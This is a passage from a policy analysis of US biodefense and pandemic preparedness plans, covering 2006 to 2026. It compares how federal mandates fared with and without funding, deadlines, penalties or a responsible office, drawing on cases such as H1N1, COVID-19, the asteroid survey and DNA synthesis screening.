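The strongest reply to the critics comes from the Atlantic Council, which now hosts the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Its *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026), published in September in response to the Post's report, argues that a reorganization should not automatically count as evidence of declining preparedness. Presidents have organized this work in different ways since at least the 1918 influenza pandemic. The Trump administration moved pandemic preparedness into the National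 Security Council, where other biodefense staff already worked, and the paper argues that the separate office had split one subject between two teams. A White House spokesperson made a similar argument to NOTUS, saying three presidential councils were handling the work together.

The argument is partly right, because an office's name and place on an organization chart are weak evidence of whether anyone will be ready to act. The 2022 strategy also removed a coordinating body, and few people would call that alone a retreat from biodefense. But a transfer should keep roughly the same work and people, and the evidence here does not fit that description. Former officials told the Post that the White House also shut the National Security Council's own health security unit. The Atlantic Council is also concerned about the reduction in staff. It wants the national security adviser to take charge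 of biodefense, more National Security Council staff to work on it, and a revised national strategy. It disagrees with the critics about what the reorganization proves, but both sides agree that too few people are doing the work.

The staff cuts do not prove that the country is less ready either. Most of the people who would respond to an outbreak work in federal agencies, state health departments and hospitals. The White House mainly lost the ability to coordinate them, and GAO had found that coordination was the weak point of the 2018 strategy. Friedrichs told the Post that the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared. He knows the work well, but he used to run the office.

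Over a longer period, the turnover looks more like a cycle. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the White House created a directorate for global health security and biological threats in the fall of 2016, according to a CSIS history. In May 2018, the White House official in charge of global health security left suddenly. Williams, in *Head of Global Health Security Ousted from White House*, reports that a spokesperson called the departure a reorganization the same week that Congo declared a new Ebola outbreak. Four months later, the first Trump administration published its biodefense strategy, with HHS in charge. After COVID-19, biodefense leadership returned to the White House and Congress created the pandemic office. The next administration let the office empty, then revived it during another outbreak.

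In this sequence, staffing rose and fell with outbreaks more than with strategies. The 2018 strategy came out soon after the White House had cut its health security post, and the 2022 strategy was formally in effect when the pandemic office lost its staff. Having a mandated strategy did not keep staff in their jobs once public attention had moved elsewhere.

### Checking a claim about every plan since 1996

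People who argue that biodefense strategies fail often cite a claim that appears in *American Biodefense* (Friedrichs 2026), which Friedrichs and three colleagues wrote for a CSIS working group. The report states that every administration since 1996 has published a plan for biological threats, but that Congress has fully funded none of them and no administration has fully implemented one. It makes this claim in one sentence, without listing the plans or giving evidence about any of them. The report has about 40 signatories, many with long experience, so it may record what insiders commonly believe. But Mauroni, in *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, calls the report's methodology troubling, while acknowledging that many of the people behind it are serious experts.

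GAO's audit supports the claim for the 2018 strategy. Congress left out the $5 million for coordination, and officials missed the 120-day deadline by at least a year. The support is weaker for the other plans. GAO documented continuing problems with biosurveillance after the 2012 strategy but did not audit whether agencies had carried out each part of it. GAO has apparently not published its review of the 2022 strategy.

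The word "fully" also makes the claim nearly impossible to disprove. A strategy with more than 240 activities would fail the test if agencies completed all but one. "Fully funded" is even harder to check, because it requires knowing what the plan costs. In 2019 agencies had trouble working out what they already spent on biodefense, let alone what the strategy would cost. A more useful record would list each activity's cost, status and responsible agency, as Stanford HAI did for the duties in the 2023 AI order. The agencies' 2019 catalogue might have become such a record if they had improved it every year.

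The government still spent heavily on biodefense. Friedrichs puts federal funding at $30.3 billion before the president's fiscal 2026 request, which proposed cutting it by about 11 percent. An analysis by the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that spending peaked in 2024. Most of that money pays for programs that agencies run separately, which is why GAO stressed coordination. HHS requested $5 million for fiscal 2020 to help coordinate these programs, about one six-thousandth of the later $30.3 billion.

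## Pandemic plans tested by outbreaks and exercises

In its audits of the biodefense strategies, GAO compared documents and procedures with standards for good planning. An outbreak is a harder test because, however carefully a plan is worded, it shows whether drugs reach the warehouses, whether factories can make enough vaccine, and whether two departments give the states the same instructions. Capacity that works when someone needs it is one of the six outcomes of a mandate, and only an event like an outbreak can demonstrate it.

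Outbreaks are a weak test of a pandemic plan because each happens only once, and the result also depends on how dangerous the virus is, how much emergency money Congress adds and who is in office. A mild virus can make a poor plan look good. An outbreak also tests only the parts of the plan that officials need that time. Exercises let officials choose a harder scenario, but the players know that nobody will die, and the organizers decide which systems to use.

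### The 324 action items of 2006

In 2003 the bird flu virus H5N1 emerged in Asia and raised fears of a human pandemic. The White House's Homeland Security Council issued a national strategy for pandemic influenza in November 2005 and an implementation plan in May 2006. Congress had not ordered the plan, but like the strategies Congress orders, it divided the work among agencies and set dates. It had 324 action items, of which 287 had a time frame and 307 had a "measure of performance" for judging whether the work was done. Most of the items were due by May 2009. In June 2009, GAO testified that the plan set no priorities among the items and gave no information about their cost.

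The council published progress reports after six months, one year and two years. In October 2008 it reported that 245 items, or 76 percent, were complete, 21 were in progress and 58 had no status. That reported completion rate is far higher than the 27 percent of duties the Stanford group could confirm as complete in its first study of AI mandates.

GAO's *Influenza Pandemic* (2009) examined a random sample of 60 items from the 286 that mainly involved six departments. The council had marked 49 of the 60 complete. GAO checked whether each item's measure covered everything the item called for, and whether the council's progress summary showed that the agencies had met the measure.

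| GAO's question about the 49 "complete" items | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the measure cover the whole task? | 23 | 26 | 0 |
| Did the summary show that agencies had met the measure? | 22 | 18 | 9 |

One item gave the Department of Homeland Security four months to develop a pandemic exercise for police and public safety officials and distribute it nationwide. More than two years later, the council had marked the item complete, even though it wrote in its own summary that the department was "continuing to work" on such exercises. Another item would be complete when all high-risk countries were cooperating to improve their reporting of outbreaks. The State Department could only encourage this, but the council marked the item complete without explanation. Eleven of the 49 items had measures that the responsible agencies could not meet on their own.

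Officials at three departments said that the council did not ask for documents to support their summaries. But representatives of nine outside organizations that had worked on action items told GAO that the council had reported the status of those items accurately. Agencies kept working on 27 of the 49 items after the council had marked them complete. GAO therefore concluded only that the true status of some items was hard to determine, and it warned against applying its results to the whole plan. The sample shows that the 76 percent figure was unreliable, but it cannot be used to estimate the correct figure.

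The council did not track 17 items, because they were meant for states, local governments and others whom the federal government cannot command. Yet the plan expected states and communities to provide most of the response. HHS had led a review of the states' own plans and found major gaps in areas such as mass vaccination, but the council left those findings out of its progress reports.

GAO's *Influenza Pandemic* (2009) included three recommendations for better tracking. GAO later closed all three as not implemented, because White House staff said in April 2011 that they did not intend to update the strategy or the plan.

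### What the money bought

In fiscal 2006 Congress also gave HHS about $5.60 billion for pandemic preparedness in supplemental appropriations, which are added outside the regular yearly budget. GAO's *Influenza Pandemic* (2011) describes how HHS spent the money and how well its purchases worked when a new influenza virus, H1N1, reached the United States in April 2009.

| Use of the 2006 money | Amount | Performance in 2009 |
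|---|---|---|
| Vaccine development, stockpiles and factories | About $3.10 billion | Two refitted factories doubled their capacity, but vaccine arrived after the peak |
| Antiviral drugs, which treat influenza | About $1.30 billion | No national shortage for adults, but a shortage for children |
| Other work, such as diagnostic tests | About $1.20 billion | One of the new tests detected the first US case |

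The test detected the first case during a clinical trial at a Navy laboratory in San Diego. The two refitted factories could start on H1N1 vaccine while still finishing the seasonal vaccine. HHS had bought 50 million courses of antiviral drugs for the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medicines and supplies. It had also paid to develop peramivir, an intravenous drug for severely ill patients, and hospitals received about 2,100 courses during the pandemic.

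The factories, drugs and test are some of the clearest step-five results in the record, because they existed before the outbreak and people used them during it. They do not show that the 324 action items were necessary, since fear of bird flu prompted both the plan and the money, and Congress could have paid for all of this without the action items. But the planning may have helped HHS decide what to buy.

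### Vaccine and supplies in the 2009 pandemic

The plan's goal was enough manufacturing capacity to offer vaccine to everyone in the country within six months of a pandemic declaration. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on June 11, 2009. That summer, HHS told states and the public to expect 120 million to 160 million doses in October. By the end of October, it had allocated about 23 million doses and shipped fewer than 17 million.

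Vaccine supply lagged well behind the disease, according to GAO's weekly figures. New cases peaked at an estimated 6 million to 9 million in the last week of October. Shipments peaked at 14 million doses in the week of December 18, when new cases had fallen below 1 million. By December 11, six months after the declaration, distributors had shipped about 70 million doses for a population of roughly 307 million. The total was still slightly under 120 million at the end of January, although by then low demand was probably holding back orders as well. About half of adults were willing to be vaccinated when the outbreak began, according to a RAND study, but only about 23 percent got the vaccine.

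The unrealistic forecast also forced health departments to cancel vaccination clinics they had already advertised. In a Gallup poll in early November, 54 percent of adults said the federal government was doing a poor or very poor job of supplying vaccine. HHS's forecasts improved that month, after it put its own staff in the factories and required manufacturers to report their schedules in a standard way. Neither step needed new technology, so HHS could have arranged both before the pandemic.

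On April 26 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the HHS agency that managed the stockpile, released a quarter of the stockpile's influenza supplies: 11 million courses of antiviral drugs and 39 million masks, respirators, gowns and gloves. Every state had its share by May 3, which met the government's goal. Some deliveries still had problems. Nebraska officials expected one at 6:30 in the morning, but it came at 2:30 and held only two cases of gloves. Some of the respirators were models that hospitals did not normally use, so staff had to be fitted again, and one Washington county did not have the equipment for that.

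Earlier exercises had assumed a pandemic so severe that states would use all their supplies quickly, so nobody had planned for leftovers. Vermont was still paying to store unused supplies in June 2010. GAO reported that HHS planned to spend $257 million of its remaining 2009 emergency money on replenishing the stockpile, but HHS had not finished spending the money at that point. In 2019 HHS described the country's stocks of N95 respirators, which filter out fine particles, as limited and difficult to restock.

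Much of the plan went unused. Planners had prepared for a pandemic as severe as that of 1918 that would start in birds overseas, but the 2009 H1N1 pandemic was milder and appeared first in North America. The White House had to write a separate framework for it. GAO's 2009 sample included 10 items that agencies were to carry out during an outbreak, such as restricting travel or cargo. By late May 2009, H1N1 had triggered only one of them, an instruction to the Department of Transportation to monitor disruptions. Officials reasonably said that the others might matter in a worse pandemic, but H1N1 did not test them.

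CDC abandoned its plan for distributing vaccine because it had a better option. The plan called for manufacturers to ship directly to a limited number of state sites, an arrangement that existed only for emergencies. CDC instead used the private distributor that already delivered vaccines for a federal childhood vaccination program. That service worked better because it was in daily use, with a contract and staff already in place. State officials generally praised the choice, although some complained that the distributor would not ship fewer than 100 doses to a site.

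Emergency money makes it harder to judge the earlier planning. Congress gave HHS another $6.15 billion to spend from June 2009, more than it had provided in 2006. HHS used about $1.72 billion of it for vaccine production and supplies, and about $1.49 billion to support state and local responses. An association of state health officials concluded that its members could not have responded as effectively without the grants.

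### Relationships that the documents leave out

Many of the officials GAO interviewed valued the planning process more than the plan itself. While drafting and tracking the plan, the White House had held interagency meetings, weekly at first and every two weeks from the spring of 2008. Agencies also held joint exercises. HHS officials said coordination in 2009 was much easier as a result, and Department of Homeland Security officials said they knew whom to call when H1N1 appeared. In its reply to GAO's 2009 audit, the department credited the plan itself with building these networks and claimed that the networks had greatly reduced the pandemic's impact.

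The department offered no measurement of that impact and was defending its own work, but some state officials agreed that the relationships were valuable. Health officials in Georgia spoke to their CDC contacts daily and attributed that to ties formed beforehand. In Washington State, experience with closing schools in Seattle helped persuade CDC to change its national advice and focus on keeping sick children at home. These benefits would not appear in a count of completed action items, because an agency could forget an exercise's written report and still gain from the contacts its staff had made.

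Relationships among officials did not resolve who was in charge during the H1N1 pandemic. The plan gave HHS the medical response and Homeland Security the overall coordination. GAO had warned that it was unclear how this division would work and had recommended that the departments rehearse it. In four of the five states GAO studied, officials said the two departments had failed to coordinate what they told the states early in the pandemic. Georgia's emergency managers recalled that at one point Homeland Security asked for laboratory confirmation of cases while HHS also accepted diagnoses based on symptoms. The overlap eased when it became clear that the pandemic was mainly a medical problem and HHS took the lead. H1N1 was mild enough that the departments never had to settle the issue.

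In June 2009, Jeff Levi of Trust for America's Health, a public health group, said that pandemic planning had "paid off", according to Infection Control Today's *Report Finds 10 Lessons Learned From the H1N1 Outbreak* (2009). But the analysis his group published with two others found that a more severe outbreak would quickly overwhelm basic public health services.

### Crimson Contagion

Ten years later, HHS tested plans for a more severe pandemic in its Crimson Contagion exercise. The exercise ran from August 13 to 16, 2019, with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional health coalitions, and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists carried a new bird flu virus out of China, and the exercise began 47 days after the first US case. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

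HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes problems with the department's authority and funding to lead a pandemic response. Two plans, from 2017 and 2018, made HHS the lead agency in a pandemic, with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinating support. But a 2003 presidential directive put the secretary of homeland security in charge of federal operations, and a 2016 directive allowed another department to lead without giving it the means to do so. After a disaster, FEMA can assign tasks to other agencies and pay for them from a standing fund, but HHS had neither the power nor the money to do this.

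Some participants thought HHS led the whole response, while others thought it led only the medical side. HHS and FEMA sent the White House separate briefings for senior leaders that differed somewhat in content, and officials did not know which to use. States were unsure where to send requests, and some never got an answer. The same confusion had occurred in spring 2009, and the two departments had spent another decade writing plans since then.

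Money and supplies were also short. HHS estimated that in a pandemic this severe it would immediately need more than $10 billion for vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment, and it expected that an emergency appropriation could take two months or more. The country could not make enough of almost any of these products, and other nations would compete for the same imports. Officials also did not know whether or how they could use the Defense Production Act, which was later used in 2023 to require reports from AI developers, to make companies produce supplies.

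Since 2013, the law has required HHS to send Congress a five-year budget plan for medical countermeasures. The plan can show lawmakers how much money is missing, but it does not provide that money, and HHS's exercise report still recommended a $10 billion contingency fund.

Parts of the exercise worked well. Federal staff agreed on what information leaders would need and tested a common template for reporting it. States found weaknesses in their own plans and said they would fix them. According to the report, some problems came from the exercise itself. For example, CDC did not use all the systems it would use in a real pandemic.

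There is little sign that the main problems were solved before COVID-19 arrived. The assistant secretary in charge signed the report's cover letter on December 9, 2019, almost four months after the exercise, and the report is dated January 2020. It still lists the remedies as things that HHS, the White House or Congress "should" do. A September 2019 executive order addressed influenza vaccines, but the part the report cites told HHS to estimate costs. HuffPost, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reported that the administration had done little about many of the exercise's lessons.

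Five months was too short to build factories, but long enough for the president to sign a memorandum naming one lead agency. GAO had raised the question of leadership 12 years earlier. Few outsiders could press for a decision because the report was restricted to people with a need to know. HHS released it in September 2020 in response to a freedom-of-information request.

The exercise did help some participants. Dozens of staff from Connecticut's health department took part, and many of them were leading the state's response to COVID-19 by the following spring, according to Government Technology. Officials described the same benefit after H1N1, and it is just as hard to measure here.

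### COVID-19

The United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on January 21, 2020, six weeks after the date on HHS's cover letter. The health secretary declared a public health emergency ten days later. The Democratic majority of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) criticized the slow pace after that. It noted that blood samples later showed the virus had been in the country since mid-December, and that the administration waited until March 16, 55 days after the first confirmed case, to act more broadly. The White House issued its national advice on avoiding gatherings that day.

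GAO reported in 2021 that the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services (HHS) had developed a range of joint response plans for biological incidents. In 2020 the government abandoned much of the structure in those plans. The president put the vice president in charge of the response in late February, and in March FEMA took over the coordination that the plans had given to HHS. This may have been the right decision, because the exercise had shown that HHS lacked the powers to lead and FEMA had them.

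Two obstacles in the exercise proved smaller than participants had feared. HHS had written that a nationwide emergency declaration under the main disaster-relief law was unlikely, but the president made one on March 13, opening FEMA's fund. HHS had also warned of a long wait for money, but an $8.3 billion package became law 11 days after the White House asked Congress for emergency funds on February 24. Most of the 45 days between the first confirmed case and the new money had passed before the White House asked. A deadline or a better plan might not have made it ask sooner.

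In the spring of 2020, hospitals ran short of respirators and other protective equipment as countries competed for imports, and the shortage was as serious as the exercise had predicted. GAO also criticized inconsistent federal guidance and a lack of openness about what the national stockpile held.

Vaccines were the greatest success. The first received emergency authorization in December 2020, less than 11 months after the first confirmed US case. The 2009 H1N1 vaccine had taken only about six months, but manufacturers made it by their usual method for seasonal influenza, whereas nobody had ever licensed a vaccine against a human coronavirus. The government had already paid for years of research on coronaviruses and new types of vaccine. Its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority had overseen the 2009 vaccine purchases and knew how to contract with manufacturers. Most of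 the money came in 2020, however, so the result doesn't show what preparedness budgets would have achieved without emergency funds.

It is harder to say how much the written plans contributed, because nobody has reviewed the response as a whole. After H1N1, the White House asked each agency to review its own part, and by April 2011 it had not decided whether to combine the results. The Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs (2024) at Texas A&M University reported that it knew of no comprehensive government review of the COVID-19 response. According to GAO, agencies also did not routinely work together to trace problems that recurred in exercises and real events, and had no shared process for setting exercise priorities. Without such coordination, a problem such as an unclear lead agency could be identified in 2009 and again in 2019 without anyone being responsible for fixing it.

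### Disease surveillance in 2026

The most recent evidence concerns detection, the first step in a pandemic response. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), published in July, describes how CDC tracks new diseases through about 3,000 state and local health departments, along with laboratories, hospitals and other agencies. CDC has several working systems that collect data on emergency-room symptoms, sewage samples and confirmed cases. States share case data with it voluntarily. CDC officials and others told GAO that detection still relies on doctors noticing something unusual and reporting it by phone.

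GAO brought together 18 experts in April and May 2025 to suggest improvements. One problem they discussed was that no central authority directs surveillance across the agencies responsible for people, livestock and wildlife, so cooperation is inconsistent. They proposed a leadership group drawn from all of these fields. GAO had called for a designated leader 15 years earlier. HHS responded to the experts' proposal by pointing to an existing coordination unit for human and animal health. GAO did not endorse the experts' suggestions or test how well any of the surveillance systems work, so its report is better evidence about coordination than about whether the systems would catch the next outbreak early.

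GAO put HHS's leadership of public health emergencies on its list of high-risk government programs in January 2022, partly because the data HHS used for COVID-19 were incomplete and inconsistent. It was still on the list in February 2025, when 83 of GAO's recommendations on public health emergencies had not been implemented. Agencies do cooperate without a central authority. For example, CDC has used the Agriculture Department's records of infected livestock to decide where to look for human cases of H5N1, the virus that prompted the 2006 plan. By March 2026 the United States had confirmed 71 human cases of bird flu in two years.

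## Comparing mandates with and without money, penalties or a responsible office

Congress funded pandemic preparedness in the same fiscal year that the White House issued its influenza plan, so we cannot tell from the 2009 pandemic what the plan would have achieved alone. With other mandates, it is easier to separate the effect of a document from the effect of its backing, which can be money for the work, a penalty for not doing it, or an office responsible for it. The comparison is most convincing when one law applies to two agencies with different backing, or to one agency before and after its backing changed. Comparing different laws is less convincing because they also differ in subject, difficulty and political support.

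### One privacy law, two departments

The E-Government Act of 2002 required agencies to assess the effect on privacy before they buy or build computer systems that hold personal information. An agency must write the assessment, have a senior official review it, and publish it if practicable. OMB's instructions added that each assessment should identify the risks, discuss alternatives and explain what the agency changed as a result.

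Bamberger and Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, compared how two departments met this duty for the same technology, a chip that a device can scan by radio. The State Department wanted to put the chips in passports, and the Department of Homeland Security wanted them in forms carried by foreign visitors as part of the US-VISIT border program.

| | State Department passports | Homeland Security visitor forms |
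|---|---|---|
| Data on the chip | Photo and details from the passport's data page | An identifying number only |
| Length of the assessment | About a page and a half | Two assessments, of eight and 33 pages |
| Treatment of privacy risks | None | Lists threats and measures against them |
| Official in charge | An assistant secretary with other duties | A chief privacy officer who reported to the secretary |
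| Result | Final rule added protections, and the rollout came a year late | Department dropped the chips in 2007 |

State Department staff had discussed "skimming", which means reading a passport chip without the holder's knowledge, as early as January 2003. The department did not order tests for it until February 2005, months after finishing an assessment that never mentioned the chips. It added shielding to the cover, a locking code and encryption only after public criticism. OMB let agencies decide whether to assess systems that held information about foreigners, and Homeland Security chose to do so. Its privacy officer then met privacy and immigration groups, and later versions of the assessment reflected their concerns.

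Both departments had the same law and the same instructions, so the wording of the mandate can't explain this difference. Bamberger and Mulligan point to three things that only Homeland Security had. Congress had required it to have a privacy officer, the first such post created by federal statute. Nuala O'Connor Kelly, the first to hold it, came from the privacy profession and kept the department and the White House from editing her office's assessments. She hired lawyers and technologists with privacy experience and placed specialists inside the operating units, including US-VISIT. She also persuaded the secretary to set up a committee of outside experts that met quarterly and questioned officials. At State, privacy was one of many duties for the assistant secretary for administration, just as AI was one of many duties for most agencies' chief AI officers.

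The dates weaken part of this explanation. Homeland Security named the committee's first members in February 2005, and both assessments date from 2004, so the committee could have influenced only the later stages of the program. Congress also gave the two departments different amounts of attention. Bamberger and Mulligan describe oversight as weak everywhere and found only two hearings with any sustained discussion of privacy assessments, but Homeland Security's privacy officers were the witnesses at both. In December 2003 Senator Joseph Lieberman, who wrote the 2002 law, publicly criticized the department for not having assessed US-VISIT, and it published the first assessment within about two months. His criticism may explain the assessment's timing but not its quality, which probably did depend on having people who knew how to write one.

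Homeland Security complied poorly as a department despite having a good program. In fiscal 2006, by agencies' own figures, it lacked a proper assessment for 76 percent of the systems that needed one, the worst rate among the poor performers that Bamberger and Mulligan list. State reported assessments for 151 percent of its systems, apparently because it counted them differently, so the figures can't be used to rank the two departments.

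By then Homeland Security's arrangement was weakening. A new secretary moved authority over privacy to a central policy office. Kelly resigned, her post was vacant for ten months, and her successor had less expertise and weaker ties to the profession. The statute kept the post but could not preserve the influence Kelly had built with the previous secretary's support. Bamberger and Mulligan call their findings preliminary, and two programs are too few to show which of the three factors mattered most.

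### A catastrophe plan with no due date

Congress can also give one half of a mandate more backing than the other. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023, covers dangers that could set back civilization worldwide, such as severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and threats from new technologies. As codified, it assigns the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA a series of tasks.

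| Task | Due |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks and report to four congressional committees | December 23, 2023, then every ten years |
| Add an annex to each of the federal government's joint emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe | No date |
| Lead a national exercise to test the strategy | Within a year of adding the annex |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | Within a year of the exercise |

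The assessment had to include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years and, where feasible, the likelihood of each threat. It also had to forecast how the risk would change over the next decade. The annex is harder to write because planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed at once, that state governments are "largely inoperable", and that the military is too busy fighting a conflict to help.

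The department's science directorate and FEMA assigned the assessment to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs for the department. RAND published it in 2024, after the Act's deadline, although the department may have sent the committees something earlier. There is no public sign that the department has written the annex or that FEMA has run the exercise. Emergency plans are sometimes restricted, so an annex could exist without outsiders knowing.

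Even if the department has not written the annex, it has not missed a deadline. The exercise is due only after the annex exists, and the final report only after the exercise, so the department can postpone all three tasks indefinitely. If Congress had required the annex by December 2024, the exercise would have been due by December 2025 and the report by December 2026, and a committee would know whom to ask about a delay.

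The contrast between the assessment and the annex suggests that a date matters, but the two tasks also differ in other ways. A contractor can write an assessment, but an annex needs many agencies to decide who will supply food, power and medical care, and a contractor can't decide that for them. According to the U.S. Code, the Act also gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the required assessments and reports. The secretary can therefore ask other departments for their part of the annex but can't make them write it, the same weakness GAO found in the biosurveillance center.

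The role of FEMA, the responsible office, has also been uncertain. The Trump administration and some members of Congress have been considering changes to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*. An agency that may soon lose some of its duties has little reason to start on one that has no deadline and no funding in the Act itself.

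### Finding 90 percent of the dangerous asteroids

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find and track 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids and comets at least 140 meters (460 feet) across by 2020. Objects that large can devastate a region. Congress required yearly reports on the survey but set no penalty for missing the deadline, and NASA missed it by a wide margin.

NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 11,373 known asteroids above that size and estimates that another 14,000 exist, so about 45 percent have been found. The chairman of a House subcommittee put the share at 44 percent, according to the space journalist Leonard David, and a NASA official said in February 2026 that the agency had located about 40 percent, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. To reach the goal, NASA must find about as many again as it has found so far. It has done much better with asteroids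 more than a kilometer across, finding 874 and expecting only about 50 more.

The law that set NASA's goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids came with neither money nor staff. Physics Today's *NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids* (2014) describes an audit by NASA's inspector general, who predicted six years before the deadline that the agency would miss the goal. Funding had risen tenfold in the previous five years, but that increase began about four years after Congress set the goal. The audit blamed too few staff and poor organization.

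In 2014 NASA had one full-time employee running its survey program for asteroids and comets. The inspector general recommended expanding the program, and NASA used that recommendation to justify a Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which opened in January 2016. According to NASA OIG's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*, the office's first head has since retired, leaving one full-time federal employee and fewer than ten people who contribute part of their time. The office has fewer procedural requirements than an ordinary NASA program, which gives it flexibility but makes it harder to argue for money and to track progress.

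An office alone can't finish the asteroid survey, however, which depends on a telescope. NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope designed for the search, in 2028. The inspector general expects it to finish the survey after 10 to 12 years of operation, between 2038 and 2040, about two decades after the deadline. NASA has no further asteroid search missions planned, and its budget projections show planetary defense funding dropping after fiscal 2027.

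The telescope's benefit is hard to calculate because sources differ on the share of objects found by 2014. The inspector general's office now puts it at 24 percent. At the average pace since then, NASA would not reach 90 percent until about 2049, so the telescope would save roughly a decade. But Physics Today put the 2014 share at 10 percent, which implies a faster average pace since then. At that pace, NASA would reach 90 percent around 2040 even without the telescope. Both projected dates are probably too early, because astronomers tend to find the brightest objects first.

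The case is still good evidence that a goal alone doesn't produce equipment. Congress set the target in 2005, but the instrument that could meet it will not launch until 2028. The target did let people outside NASA check its progress, which an instruction to "prioritize" a risk would not. Because the target is a single number, an auditor could predict in 2014 that NASA would miss it, and members of Congress could question NASA about it at a hearing more than a decade later.

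### DNA screening, fifteen months late

On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the Biden administration's 2024 framework for screening synthetic DNA orders, which dates from the period of Executive Order 14110, within 90 days. The White House released the replacement on November 5, 2026, fifteen months after the deadline. Until then, HHS's preparedness agency said on its web page about the 2024 framework only that agencies would revise or replace it (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

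Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA or RNA only from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the main requirements. Suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) with software that NIST has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop DNA printers must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorized.

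The late policy is stronger than the 2024 framework it replaced, which relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. It also penalizes violations. A researcher can lose federal funding at once and be barred from it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a reason to check what their laboratories buy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

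The delay still pushed back the policy's full effect by about 15 months. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, after a 340-day phase-in, but would have done so in July 2026 if the White House had issued it on time with the same phase-in. A policy written in 90 days might have been different, though, and nobody can tell from the dates alone whether the extra time went into better rules or was lost to staff shortages at the White House.

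Whether the policy works will depend mostly on its coverage. Critics have identified several gaps:

- Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them together.
- The policy binds only people who take federal money, so it leaves out private laboratories, companies and individuals.
- It applies to new benchtop machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many already in use, which manufacturers may take back but don't have to.
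- Gronvall also notes that the rules apply only in the United States, and that researchers can alter a pathogen's DNA without ordering any.

Because of these gaps, every federally funded laboratory could obey the policy without removing the danger. Suppose seven of ten suppliers sell to universities and get certified, while the other three sell only to private customers and screen nothing. Anyone trying to buy a dangerous sequence could go to one of those three. Esvelt hopes that the policy will push companies to screen all their customers, but NTI points out that nothing requires suppliers with both kinds of customer to do so. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that requirements for access to the American market could spread screening abroad too.

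A better test would look at suppliers. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Joshua Monrad and two colleagues at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, set goals for 2030. More than 80 percent of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The example's seven out of ten suppliers would fall short of the first goal. The three also want to avoid publishing enough detail for a criminal to find the weakest supplier, which is sensible but limits what outsiders can learn about whether the policy is working.

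NIST has the most work and no assured money for it. It must write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, verify the screening software and test suppliers with mock orders. The policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the money will come in time. If NIST verified no software by October 2027, no supplier could qualify, and the government would have to postpone the rule or leave researchers without a supplier. The condition on research funding puts strong pressure on universities but does not directly push NIST to work faster.

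The policy is also easy to reverse. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked Congress to put screening into law to prevent "policy whiplash" between administrations, which would discourage companies from investing in screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in calling for a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and mock attacks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Given this support from industry and both parties, some kind of screening rule might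 have come even without the 2025 order.

### Fenced funds

The DNA policy threatens people who receive federal money. Congress can also threaten an agency that owes it a document, by withholding some of the agency's funds until the document arrives. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 did this to the office of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The office could have only 75 percent of its travel money until he gave the Armed Services committees unedited video of military strikes on boats in Latin American waters that the administration said carried drugs, The Independent reported. Hegseth also had to deliver a report on lessons from the war in Ukraine, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA requires Hegseth to submit ‘unedited video’ of boat strikes*.

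The penalty was well targeted in that it fell on the official who could release the video and took no equipment or training from troops. But it was small compared with the $890 billion the act authorized for defense and related programs. Hegseth could withhold the video if he gave up a quarter of one office's travel budget.

The fence doesn't seem to have fully worked. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put another travel restriction into its fiscal 2027 bill. It again demanded unedited video of the boat strikes, and it also asked for the investigation into the bombing of an Iranian girls' school that February. Because the boat strikes had continued, some of the video may have been new. Defense News' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* says that the office could spend no more than 25 percent of its travel money until the documents arrived.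 If so, the frozen share would rise from a quarter to three-quarters. The House committee's bill had no travel restriction (The Washington Times, 2026), so the two chambers would have to settle whether to keep it.

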